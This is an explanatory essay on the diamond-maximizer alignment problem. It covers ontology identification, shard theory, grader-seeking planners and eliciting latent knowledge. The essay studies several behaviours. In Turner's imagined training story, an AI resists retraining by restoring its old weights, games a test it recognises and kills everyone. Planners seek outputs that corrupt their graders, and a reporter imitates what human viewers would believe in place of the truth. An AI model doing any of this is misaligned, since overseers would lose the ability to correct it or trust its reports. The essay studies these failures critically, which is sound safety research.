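The agent needs a rule that reattaches its goal to the new model. The tutorial *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding. A common-sense rule would redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether nuclei with different numbers of them all count. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons. Most of the rest is carbon-13, with seven, and there is a trace of carbon-14, with eight, which decays into nitrogen after about 8,000 years on average. A goal written for indivisible atoms doesn't specify which of the three to include. Yudkowsky's definition includes them all by allowing any number of neutrons, but he could write it only because he knew that neutrons exist.

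The choice can matter even if it seems trivial. The tutorial compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something we should care about as we care about people. Someone who had only ever met humans and rocks wouldn't need an answer. Once we think of people as having brains with various parts and abilities, we have to decide which of these matter. Any rule for translating "person" into brain parts includes such a decision, even if we don't notice it.

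Quantum physics also makes it unclear which carbon atoms count as diamond. A quantum state can combine an arrangement in which a carbon atom has four carbon neighbours with one in which it has three. If the first arrangement has a weight of 0.7, the atom could count as 0.7 of a diamond atom, or as a whole one because the weight is above half. *Diamond maximizer* leaves such details to the reader. Programmers could choose a rule, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more basic. Programmers who write the goal in terms of today's physics may therefore be repeating the mistake of those who wrote it in terms of atoms.

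Problems would probably arise well before any discovery in physics. A realistic agent can't track every atom, so it would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would reorganise these concepts whenever it found a more efficient arrangement. If its programmers located its concept of carbon by showing it graphite and diamonds and watching which parts of its model responded, they would have to start again after the next reorganisation. According to the Arbital article, nobody had yet proposed a mathematical account of how to assign probabilities in a model with several levels of detail, even assuming unlimited computing power.

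The agent could also ask its programmers when it is unsure what to count, but the ontology identification problem could disable this way of correcting mistakes, because "programmer" is another concept from the agent's old model. If the agent thinks of programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, it might be unable to find anyone to ask after it discovers quantum fields.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

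Four years before the Arbital article, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed an automatic method for translating an agent's goal from an old model of the world to a new one. De Blanc says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal may no longer be well defined. His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. The agent has utilities for the states of its old model but none for those of its new, more accurate one.

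De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then a weighted average of the utilities of the old states *t*:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To choose φ, he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse.) Good maps let each model stand in for the other. We can start with a new state, translate it with φ, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back with ψ. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should also lead to the right sensor readings. If T is a model's table of probabilities for the results of one action, the mismatch for that action is:

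D(T_new ‖ ψ T_old φ) + D(T_old ‖ φ T_new ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all the actions and for the sensor readings, and searches for the two maps that minimize the total.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best map de Blanc found in ten runs and the resulting utilities for this goal. The last column applies the same map to a goal he did not try, standing in the old location 2.

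| New location | Old location, with probability | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (certain) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 (certain) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 (certain) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 (certain) | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the intuitive answer for de Blanc's own goal, and the agent walks to the right end. This case is easy because the agent's sensor identifies the ends of the corridor in both models. With the other goal, the middle of the corridor is worth about half as much as location 2. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody ever expressed a preference about the middle, which the old model didn't contain.

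De Blanc says that the agent can translate a state into the other model and back with little loss. This is true for states that start in the old model, where locations 2 and 3 come back as themselves about 85% of the time and the two end locations always do. The claim is too strong for states that start in the new model, because the middle location comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

He presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt and lists many of its limits. Both models must have the same sensors, actions and time step length, and the method doesn't handle continuous quantities. The search can also end with a poor map, so he ran it ten times. Above all, the method is impractical for large models. Even a toy diamond with 300 atoms, each either properly bonded or not, has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible states, and every state needs its own row in the table.

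De Blanc's method has another weakness that more computing power would not fix. It chooses φ by comparing how states behave and how they look to the sensors, without using any information about what the programmers value. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as other carbon but eventually turns into nitrogen. A programmer who wants diamonds that last for ever and one who wants every nucleus to have six protons would disagree about whether the diamonds could contain it. But if both wrote their goals in the same atomic model, the method would give them the same translation.

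In a philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Rao Pärnpuu argued that researchers had used one name for several problems, which vary in difficulty and need different methods. One broad group concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides the world. The longer corridor and the isotopes both belong to this group. A worse case is a goal about something that turns out not to exist. An agent told to collect caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists thought heat consisted of, can't fulfil its goal by dividing caloric into finer parts.

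### Is diamond a misleading example?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who read *Diamond maximizer*, doubted that the task was much easier than the real problem. He had good grounds to doubt this about the full version, which includes nearly all the theoretical problems about reliable agents in Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda. He suggested imagining a world full of hypercomputers that can answer questions about machines like themselves. This would keep the problems that arise when an agent reasons about itself but remove those caused by limited computing power. The unreflective version removes both, which simplifies the task much further.

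A commenter on Arbital's other article made an objection that also applies to the unreflective version. The commenter argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. According to the commenter, everyone already agrees that this approach is hopeless for human values, and it looks almost as hopeless for diamond. The commenter expected a practical system to learn what words refer to from its experience. If its understanding of physics later changed, it could relearn the meaning of "programmer" by the same process, or its idea of a programmer might simply adjust along with its other beliefs. Six months later, the commenter still thought the objection was serious and reported that Nick Bostrom had independently raised it.

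This seems right as a criticism of AIXI-atomic, since people did not stop recognising diamonds when physicists discovered the proton. But the commenter accepted that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, and learning from experience doesn't obviously solve it. Suppose programmers give the agent labelled pictures and tell it to maximise whatever causes the ones marked "diamond". The tutorial *ontology identification* points out that the causes include the light reflected from the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. More pictures might rule out some of these, but nobody has stated which pictures would be enough to single out the stone.

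Arbital also describes a stranger risk, which it credits to Christiano. A distant superintelligence might run many simulations of agents in the same position as this one. The agent could then conclude that it is probably in one of the simulations, and that the cause of its pictures is whatever the superintelligence has chosen. This could matter only for an agent able to reason about distant superintelligences, as the diamond maximiser would be.

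The programmers could instead restrict the agent to models written in a language they can read, and search these for the structure of diamond. The agent's concept of diamond, if it has one, might be category number 803,844 on a long list, but the programmers wouldn't need to know the number. A program could look for objects made of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, each bonded to four similar objects, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. This seems more promising than a fixed list of type numbers, though the tutorial's description, taken literally, would miss the 1% of carbon that has seven neutrons. The approach also assumes that an accurate model written in a readable language would represent diamond in a recognisable way. The model might instead be a description, in that language, of a computer running a quite different and unreadable program.

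### When a concept is sure to translate

All these proposals depend on the AI's model containing something that corresponds to our idea of diamond. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those parts with different hidden variables.

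Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of gas in a container at a steady temperature. Alice can work out the temperature very precisely from either portion alone. Once she knows it, the details of one portion tell her almost nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, and Bob's variables account for everything connecting X₁ and X₂, then Bob's variables determine Alice's. Either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature, so the temperature is part of what the two have in common, and Bob's variables must contain everything they have in common.

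No weaker condition on Alice's variable would guarantee this. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each portion alone determines her variable.

The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always wins both batches. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first winner.

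Diamond looks like a good candidate for a natural latent. We can learn a crystal's structure from any piece of it, and once we know the structure, measuring the vibrations in one piece probably does little to help us predict those in a distant piece. If so, an AI that fully explains what the pieces have in common must have the structure somewhere in its model, even if it has never used the word "diamond". This improves on de Blanc's method, which can always produce a best map but doesn't guarantee that the map is good.

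The theorem doesn't specify where in the model to look. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that many sets of observations have no natural latents. The guarantee covers only observations on which the two agents' predictions agree. Its error bound is also an average over the situations the agents expect. A diamond maximiser would search for extreme and unusual situations, where a concept that is nearly always accurate could be badly wrong.

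Even when a translation exists, examples may not be enough to identify it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a rule λ that assigns a list of numbers to each case. A linear translation from an AI's ontology to a human's is a fixed matrix Ψ that turns the AI's numbers into the human's in every case:

Ψ λ_AI = λ_human

Suppose the AI counts the three isotopes separately, as (n₁₂, n₁₃, n₁₄), and the human has a single number for carbon. The matrix (1 1 1) adds all three counts, while (1 1 0) leaves out carbon-14. If the programmers check the translation only on samples without carbon-14, both matrices give the right total, so the samples can't show which one the programmers would want.

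## Training an AI to make diamonds

Yudkowsky and de Blanc both assumed that programmers would write an agent's goal. Developers now get most of an AI's behaviour from training instead. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights, and an automatic procedure changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's performance. The diamond problem then becomes how to train an AI so that it tries to make diamonds, and keeps trying after it has become far more capable than its developers.

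In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner answered with a story about one imaginary AI, from its first training data to its conquest of the world. He admits that he made up many of the details and that many will turn out to be wrong. He wanted the story to be concrete enough to expose gaps in his understanding. He also wanted to argue that simple, familiar training methods might be enough to produce an AI that makes diamonds.

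### Turner's training story

A large network first learns to predict parts of its data, such as text and images, and in doing so picks up concepts like "diamond" without anyone defining them. The developers include more material about diamonds in this data than usual. Next the network learns to control a body by imitating people in a simulation, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. The developers then move the network into a real robot.

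After that the developers use reinforcement learning, and reward the AI when it goes near a diamond. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the weights roughly like this:

change in weights ∝ Σ R × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the network takes an action in a situation, R is the reward that followed, and ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. Training makes rewarded actions more common and penalised ones rarer. Turner expects the easiest change to be connecting a concept the network already has to a movement it can already make, so that it walks towards a diamond when there is one.

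He calls this kind of learned influence a shard. A shard affects decisions only in some situations, much as a person might want pretzels only when a bag is nearby. Shard theory is the view that people's values are made of shards built up by past rewards, and that an AI's values could form similarly.

Diamonds are shiny objects, so the AI might instead learn to approach shiny things or objects in general. Turner proposes replacing the diamond with other things and penalising the AI for approaching them. As a simplified example of why this could work, suppose that whenever the AI approaches something, training adds the reward to a score for each of that thing's features. After the AI approaches three diamonds, for a reward of +1 each, "diamond", "shiny" and "object" all have a score of 3. If it then approaches two sapphires and two chairs, for −1 each, "diamond" stays at 3, but "shiny" falls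 to 1 and "object" to −1.

Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 such trials. The developers could also look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, and keep adding examples until only the diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. He wanted them to do this early, before the AI knew it was in training. An AI that liked all shiny objects and understood the test could avoid the sapphires just to stop the developers from changing it.

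The tasks then get harder, and the AI has to win simulated chess games and solve mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. Because every task includes a diamond but only some include mazes, Turner expects training to strengthen the diamond shard the most. The AI should also keep its original concept of diamond, since as long as decisions based on that concept keep earning rewards, training puts little pressure on the AI to replace it with a stranger one it develops later.

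To make the AI want more diamonds and not just a few, the developers offer it gambles. In one, it can have two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the developers reward the AI for taking it and penalise it for choosing the certain two.

Eventually the AI learns enough about itself to predict how further training will change it. Turner argues that if it mainly wants diamonds by then, it will protect that goal because a version with other goals would make fewer diamonds, which is the same reason corrigibility is hard. It might, for example, set up an automatic check that restores an earlier copy of its weights if its goals start to shift. Turner thinks it would be better at this than human researchers, because it could read and edit its own weights and run experiments on copies of itself.

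By then the AI has other shards too, for gaining power, playing games, getting reward and, weakly, for human approval. These shards sometimes interfere with each other. For example, a shard for looking at diamonds might make the AI admire some nearby stones and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, even though it could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner expects the AI to remove such conflicts by rewriting itself to follow a single consistent utility function, in which diamonds count most. The AI also kills everyone, which Turner allows because the story is only about whether developers can give an AI the motive they intended.

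### Plenty of diamonds, but not the maximum

The AI that Turner proposes in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* would not be a diamond maximiser, because it would spend some of its resources on power, games and whatever else it had come to want. In a note he added in December 2022, he wrote that getting an agent to settle on maximising one quantity, such as diamonds, seems extremely hard and unnatural. He told Soares that MIRI should not have chosen this as a subproblem.

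Turner also avoids having to define "diamond". The AI responds more strongly the more something resembles a typical diamond, so it should steer towards futures full of typical diamonds without deciding how many impurities are too many. He points out that some people come to want diamonds without anyone giving them an exact definition.

This avoids much of the difficulty with isotopes, but the ontology identification problem remains. Turner's open questions include what happens to an AI's wish to be "near" diamonds when the AI, having thought it was a robot, discovers that it is a program running on many computers in a server farm. He also leaves open how to ensure that the diamond concept and the diamond shard form, and how to stop other shards from removing the diamond shard later. He regards all these as ordinary research problems, unlike finding a rule for judging plans that a superintelligence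 could not exploit, which he thinks is nearly impossible.

### Soares's objections

Soares replied in October 2022. He praised the proposal for being concrete but doubted that it would produce a general intelligence. He argued that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds. If the developers added tasks that require thought, he thought the rewards would also strengthen goals related to thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

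Turner answered that the chess games and mazes do require thought. The AI would already have learned many skills by copying people, and reinforcement learning could find better ways of combining them. He conceded that this would take a lot of trial and error. He also didn't mind if the AI came to value understanding the world, since he had never promised that it would value only diamonds.

Soares's next worry was that the AI would learn goals that only resemble the intended one. It might want glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or to be near diamonds rather than for diamonds to exist. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways his story could fail, but he thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. He also asked why the AI would learn these goals in place of the diamond goal rather than alongside it.

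One of Turner's readers had found a more specific version of this problem. The proposed training rewards the AI for going to diamonds that people have already put there, not for causing more to exist, so the AI might never think of making any and could even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. The reader suggested rewarding the AI for the total amount of diamond around it. Turner accepted that developers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he expected a desire to acquire diamonds to lead to making them anyway. As an example, he said he thought it would be cool to build a swarm of solar collectors around a star, though nobody had ever rewarded him for building one. Since the test is about making diamonds, the reader's change seems worth adopting whoever is right.

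The deepest disagreement is about what happens when the AI thinks about its own motives. Soares observed that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but that a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or might decide that the reluctance to kill at close range was a quirk. The choice depends on details of how the person reflects. People also don't always side with their strongest feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. Soares saw nothing in Turner's story to show that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds, and he expected it to fill the universe with something else.

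Turner replied that if diamonds are the AI's main motive when it considers adopting a new utility function, it will reject any function that leads to fewer diamonds. This is a good argument if the diamond shard controls that decision, but Soares doubts that it would. Another participant thought that shards for seeking power or doing science would have an advantage, because they would be more closely tied to the planning that the AI uses to reflect. The AI might then plan around its pull towards diamonds, much as many people plan around an urge to eat ice cream. Turner acknowledged that reflection seems sensitive to such details and that the subject needs more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave.

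Soares also said that Turner had answered a different question from MIRI's, because we would learn little about how to aim a mind at a chosen target from a training recipe that happened to work. Turner compared his recipe to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision. People who follow that advice do not know how the finished system will recognise a cat, but the advice is still good. The comparison is fair if the aim is to get a working system. But developers can check a vision system on thousands of pictures and fix its mistakes, which they could not do with an AI that was about to take over the world.

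### What experiments could settle

Researchers could check the facts behind several of these disputes on AI systems much weaker than Turner's. They could train small agents with his contrasting examples and then offer them sapphires, glass imitations and pictures of diamonds. They could also examine the networks to see whether "diamond" or a simpler concept drives the agents' behaviour.

The reader who noticed that nothing rewards diamond-making also predicted that such an experiment would go wrong because people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards, and training could favour a shard that fits the mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 stones the developers reward are convincing fakes. "It is a diamond" then explains 90 of the rewards, but "people would take it for a diamond" explains all 100. The reader mentioned an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned to hold itself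 in front of a ball so that human judges would think it was gripping the ball. Turner expected occasional errors to weaken the diamond shard slightly without replacing it, because the AI would have the concept of diamond before it had any concept of how people assign rewards. Researchers could test who is right by varying the share and type of fakes.

Turner's story also depends on the order of training, because an early diamond shard has to shape what the AI learns later. Another reader thought this effect might fade in very large networks, where each update changes the weights less, although developers also train such networks on more data. Researchers could test this by giving networks of different sizes the same lessons in different orders and comparing the results. Turner hopes small experiments will be informative, partly because *Let's Agree to Agree* found that different networks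 learn to classify the examples in real datasets in a similar order. That is encouraging, but the order in which a network learns to classify pictures may have little to do with how an agent acquires goals.

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) objects that the recipe omits steps nobody knows how to carry out, such as choosing the right tasks and rewards. This doesn't matter much if most reasonable choices would work, but developers would need a way to find that out before relying on it. Turner doubted that the good choices lay in a narrow range with bad ones on either side.

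Nobody can yet run an experiment on whether a motive survives the growth from a weak AI to a superintelligence, so people argue from analogies. One is that evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented birth control. Quintin Pope, who gave Turner comments on his story, thinks this is the wrong comparison because evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through how they learn and what they find rewarding, and their goals also depend on their experiences. In his view, an AI's training is more like one person's upbringing, and somebody who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to wipe out dogs after gaining enormous power. He adds that people born blind develop normal human values although they miss every visual reward, so the process that forms values can't be very delicate.

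This is a reasonable case for expecting some connection between what developers reward and what an AI ends up wanting. But one critic pointed out that people all have fairly similar brains, whereas AI developers have to find a suitable design for themselves. Another participant thought that even the comparison with evolution gave some grounds for hope, since people still tell stories and make friends as their distant ancestors did, but warned that this doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If an AI keeps 95% of its goals each time it improves itself, then after 100 improvements it has kept 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of them. The 95% is invented, but the calculation shows how small changes to an AI's goals can add up over many improvements.

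### Planners that seek high grades

In November 2022 Turner criticised a design that many alignment proposals share. One part of the AI, the planner, suggests plans, and another part, the grader, estimates how good they are. To get diamonds, the developers would build a grader that predicts how much diamond each plan will produce and train the planner to find whatever plan gets the highest grade:

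p* = argmax G(p)

Here G(p) is the grade of plan p, and argmax means the plan with the highest grade. Turner objects that a planner that fully shares this aim pursues high grades rather than diamonds. The more successfully the developers train it, the harder it will search for plans that the grader overrates.

Even random errors in a grader's estimates can mislead a planner, because choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours overestimates. This effect is called the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the planner compares more plans. Suppose that every plan would make 100 tonnes of diamond, and that the grader's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. On average, the grader overrates the best-looking of three plans by about 8 tonnes, the best-looking of 1,000 by about 32 tonnes, and the best-looking of a million by about 49 tonnes.

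A planner that understands its grader can look for far larger errors. In one of Turner's examples, the grade is the verdict of a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next century. Somewhere among the vast number of possible plans, he argues, is a sequence of commands that would damage the judgement of anyone who studied it and make the panel write down an enormous number. The planner might then face a choice like this, with invented figures:

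| Plan | Diamond it would make | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Build a diamond factory | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Carry out the commands that confuse the panel | none | 10³⁰ tonnes |

A planner that wants high grades picks the commands, while one that wants diamonds picks the factory if it can predict what each plan would do. The grade-seeking planner can pick the commands even if the panel doesn't exist, because it may calculate what such a panel would say.

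Turner noticed that the same thing would happen if the goal were to plant flowers, move a single strawberry or play noughts and crosses. If even trivial goals are this hard to grade safely, he reasoned, the difficulty must come from the design, not the goals. An alignment plan may therefore fail a simple test like making diamonds for reasons unrelated to diamonds.

He doesn't object to using a grader during training. In his own story, people reward the AI for approaching a diamond, and those grades shape what the AI wants without it having to want the grades themselves. He also accepted that some graders are impossible to fool, such as one that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else, but developers would have to work out that sequence themselves. For anything more useful, he estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader that can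 withstand an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the planner.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, thought the panel could do better. If he were on it, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants before looking at the plan, and would return an error if he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely. Turner answered that the panel's procedure would have to be perfectly robust, or the planner would find the flaw. Dai also worried that an AI that searches less thoroughly would lose to one that searches everything. Turner thought the opposite, because an AI that considers every possible plan has to waste effort defending itself against the harmful ones. He compared sensible planning to a person who thinks of about three plans and chooses one. Dai pointed out that people who plan this way still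 fall for scams and invent dangerous ideologies.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the most serious reply, arguing that an AI which wants diamonds directly has a similar problem. Suppose it finds a way to make its factories 0.001% more efficient by letting in some impurities. It would judge whether the result still counts as diamond by the concept it learned in training, which may differ from ours. Even this small gain is large across a fleet of factories, so the AI has a reason to explore the cases where the two concepts differ. It is again looking for things that score well by its own standard and badly by the developers'. According to Shah, a planner that defers to a grader has one advantage. If people aren't sure whether they want diamonds or sapphires, the best-graded plan could be to help them decide.

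One of Turner's defenders replied that an AI wanting diamonds would try to protect its concept of diamond from such errors, while an AI wanting high grades would have reason to exploit them. This difference matters only if the AI's concept was right to begin with. Shah's conclusion that it is unclear which design is better seems sounder than Turner's near-certainty. Turner's argument still shows that a good grader is not enough to make a planner safe.

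Turner predicted that an agent trained to care about its grader would make plans to study the grader. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer did something close to what he feared. But these agents had a test to pass, so the attack doesn't show that training gave them a lasting desire for high scores.

### A tongue for diamonds

John David Pressman, a programmer who writes about language models, used the diamond maximiser to explain how he expects developers to align AI. In his version, the agent has a body, learns by methods like today's deep learning, and has finite computing power, though more than a human brain. It must maximise the number of diamonds at every moment, indefinitely, and diamonds in the far future count as much as diamonds now.

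Pressman observes that animals already solve a problem like defining diamond, because they have to recognise food, and their tongues and noses detect sugar and fat chemically. Films and games have replaced much of what people used to see in person, but artificial ingredients have replaced far less of what they eat, which suggests that a tongue is harder to fool than an eye. A diamond-making AI could likewise start with a chemical sensor and build its concept of diamond on it. The photograph taped over the camera, which defeats a reward based on what the agent sees, would not register as diamond on such a sensor.

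But the agent could lick the same diamond forever. Animals avoid this because eating uses up the food, so they have to find more. A diamond maximiser should accumulate diamonds instead of consuming them, so its designers would need another way to reward it only once for each diamond. Pressman doesn't supply one. He concludes that designers should think less about which goal to put into a search for plans and more about the cycle of acting, getting feedback and learning, because that cycle determines which goals the agent learns.

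Pressman expects goals that get frequent feedback to crowd out the rest. If an agent finds a diamond once every 1,000 steps but learns something useful at every step, a reward for learning will change its weights 1,000 times as often as the reward for diamonds. The agent may end up caring mostly about becoming more intelligent. This is close to Soares's first objection to Turner, though Pressman reaches it differently. He would update the diamond-related goals at a similar rate. He doesn't recommend smoothing the process out until only a pure search for reward remains, because such an agent would discover that the most direct cause of its reward is a number in a computer chip, and pursue that number. He notes that people mostly avoid heroin, although it is intensely rewarding, because they have developed habits and purposes that lead them to refuse it. He wants AI systems to develop similar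 resistance as they learn.

For present-day models, Pressman thought that the most promising published method was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. In his description, developers first train a network to predict text. The network can't act on any idea it might have about cheating at this stage, because it only makes predictions and training corrects each one. The developers then train it to follow instructions. After that, the model judges pieces of text against the written principles, and its verdicts become the reward for further training. In Pressman's own software, the reward depends on how strongly the judging model favors "yes" over "no". The developers then test the result and try again if necessary. Too much training on a short list of principles makes a model follow them in a distorted way, so Pressman suggests stopping when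 a measure of the model's remaining uncertainty shows that it has little more to learn from them.

The method uses a judge to grade the model during training, which Turner allows. His objection would apply only if the finished model tried to please the judge. Pressman acknowledges that the method assumes a faithful judge. Someone could have planted misleading text in the judge's training data, so he expects developers to use several judges and to train some of them only on data they know to be clean. Making diamonds would expose another weakness, because the judge reads descriptions of what the AI has done, and a false description of a diamond is even easier to produce than a photograph of one.

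## Checking whether the diamond is still in the vault

A judge like Pressman's would be harder to fool if developers could make an AI tell them what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into a test problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In it, the AI guards an existing diamond rather than making new ones, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there.

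The diamond is in the SmartVault, a building with so many sensors and machines that no person can operate it well. The AI that runs it contains a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People mark which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

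The search might pick a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, as with the photograph taped over the lens. This time there is a way to catch the trick, because the predictor must have worked out that the picture would be there in order to predict that the camera would show a diamond after the theft. In that sense it "knows" about the theft. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on clear cases, such as a model that correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but answers no when asked whether the event happened.

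The owner could install more cameras, which ARC thinks is sensible. But a clever enough plan might fool them all, and the owner would be in an arms race with the vault's AI. ARC would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is there and get an honest answer.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

Developers add a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on situations where people are sure of the answer, and they hope it will stay honest in harder ones.

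Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Suppose the developers use 1,000 training videos, divided like this:

| What happens | Training videos | Is the diamond there? | Viewer's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
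|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 600 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | 300 | No | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily sticks a photograph over the lens | 100 | No | No | No | No |
| A thief replaces the camera's signal with a recording and leaves no trace | 0 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, so the data give no reason to prefer either. They disagree only about the invisible theft, which is the case the owner most needs to hear about. Mistakes by the people who label the videos would make training favour the human simulator. If 10 of the photographs fool them, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

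Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people giving feedback are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A training method that has no preference among equally capable AIs may then produce one that imitates these evaluators instead of an honest one. They also proved that if the evaluators make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will imitate the evaluators.

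The first theorem shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely. Developers might still find a method that favors the honest reporter, for example by examining how each reporter works inside. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so the two reporters would be a problem even if ontology identification were not an issue.

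### Builder and breaker

ARC looks for such a method by playing a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the breaker's world is impossible or inconsistent, but not that it is unlikely. ARC wants a strategy that works in the worst case because it fears that methods suited to weaker AI could fail soon after AI surpasses people. There could be little warning and no time to invent new methods.

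The LessWrong players attacked utility functions in a similar way, but ARC's breaker has to explain how the AI works inside. In the usual test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables and the probabilities that connect them, and people use a different one. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag", while the predictor's has a variable for the contents of every point in space. Real AI systems are messier, but ARC sees no reason why a good strategy should fail in this simpler case.

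One of the builder's proposals is to collect better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool people watching the video, and then label the video truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9 to fake the picture. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. An observer who checks three flaws at random has only a 3% chance of including the right one. The operator labels the video "gone", which matches the direct translator's answer but not the answer of a reporter that imitates the observer.

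The breaker answers with a better human simulator, which imitates an observer who checks all 100 flaws. This simulator notices flaw 9, so it again matches the labels as well as the direct translator does. But a superhuman AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. Checking every flaw a person could think of wouldn't reveal this, so the reporter would still say that the diamond is safe.

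The builder could use AI assistants to teach people about transistors first. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than producing an explanation people can follow. For example, a future network might predict how proteins fold, while training one to explain why would take more computation than anyone has. ARC wants a solution that requires only slightly more computation than training the AI without one, because developers might otherwise skip it. This requirement is reasonable, but the breaker's objection depends heavily on it.

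In another proposal, the builder leaves the data unchanged and adds a penalty that grows with the amount of the predictor's work the reporter uses. Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A thief takes the diamond at minute 10 and puts up a fake screen, which rips at minute 50. The direct translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has reached minute 10, but the human simulator has to wait until minute 50 to find out whether a viewer will notice. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator. The builder also penalises the reporter's own calculations, so that the reporter can't take the predictor's early work and calculate the rest itself.

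The breaker then imagines a thief who tampers with the camera at minute 5 and will steal the diamond at minute 10 only if nobody can ever find out. By minute 5 the predictor has enough information to show that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it really is safe becomes clear only at minute 10. A bad reporter could say "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. It would answer five minutes before the direct translator and receive a smaller penalty. Training could teach this shortcut if, in some of the ordinary videos, it became clear first that people would see a diamond and only later that the diamond was there.

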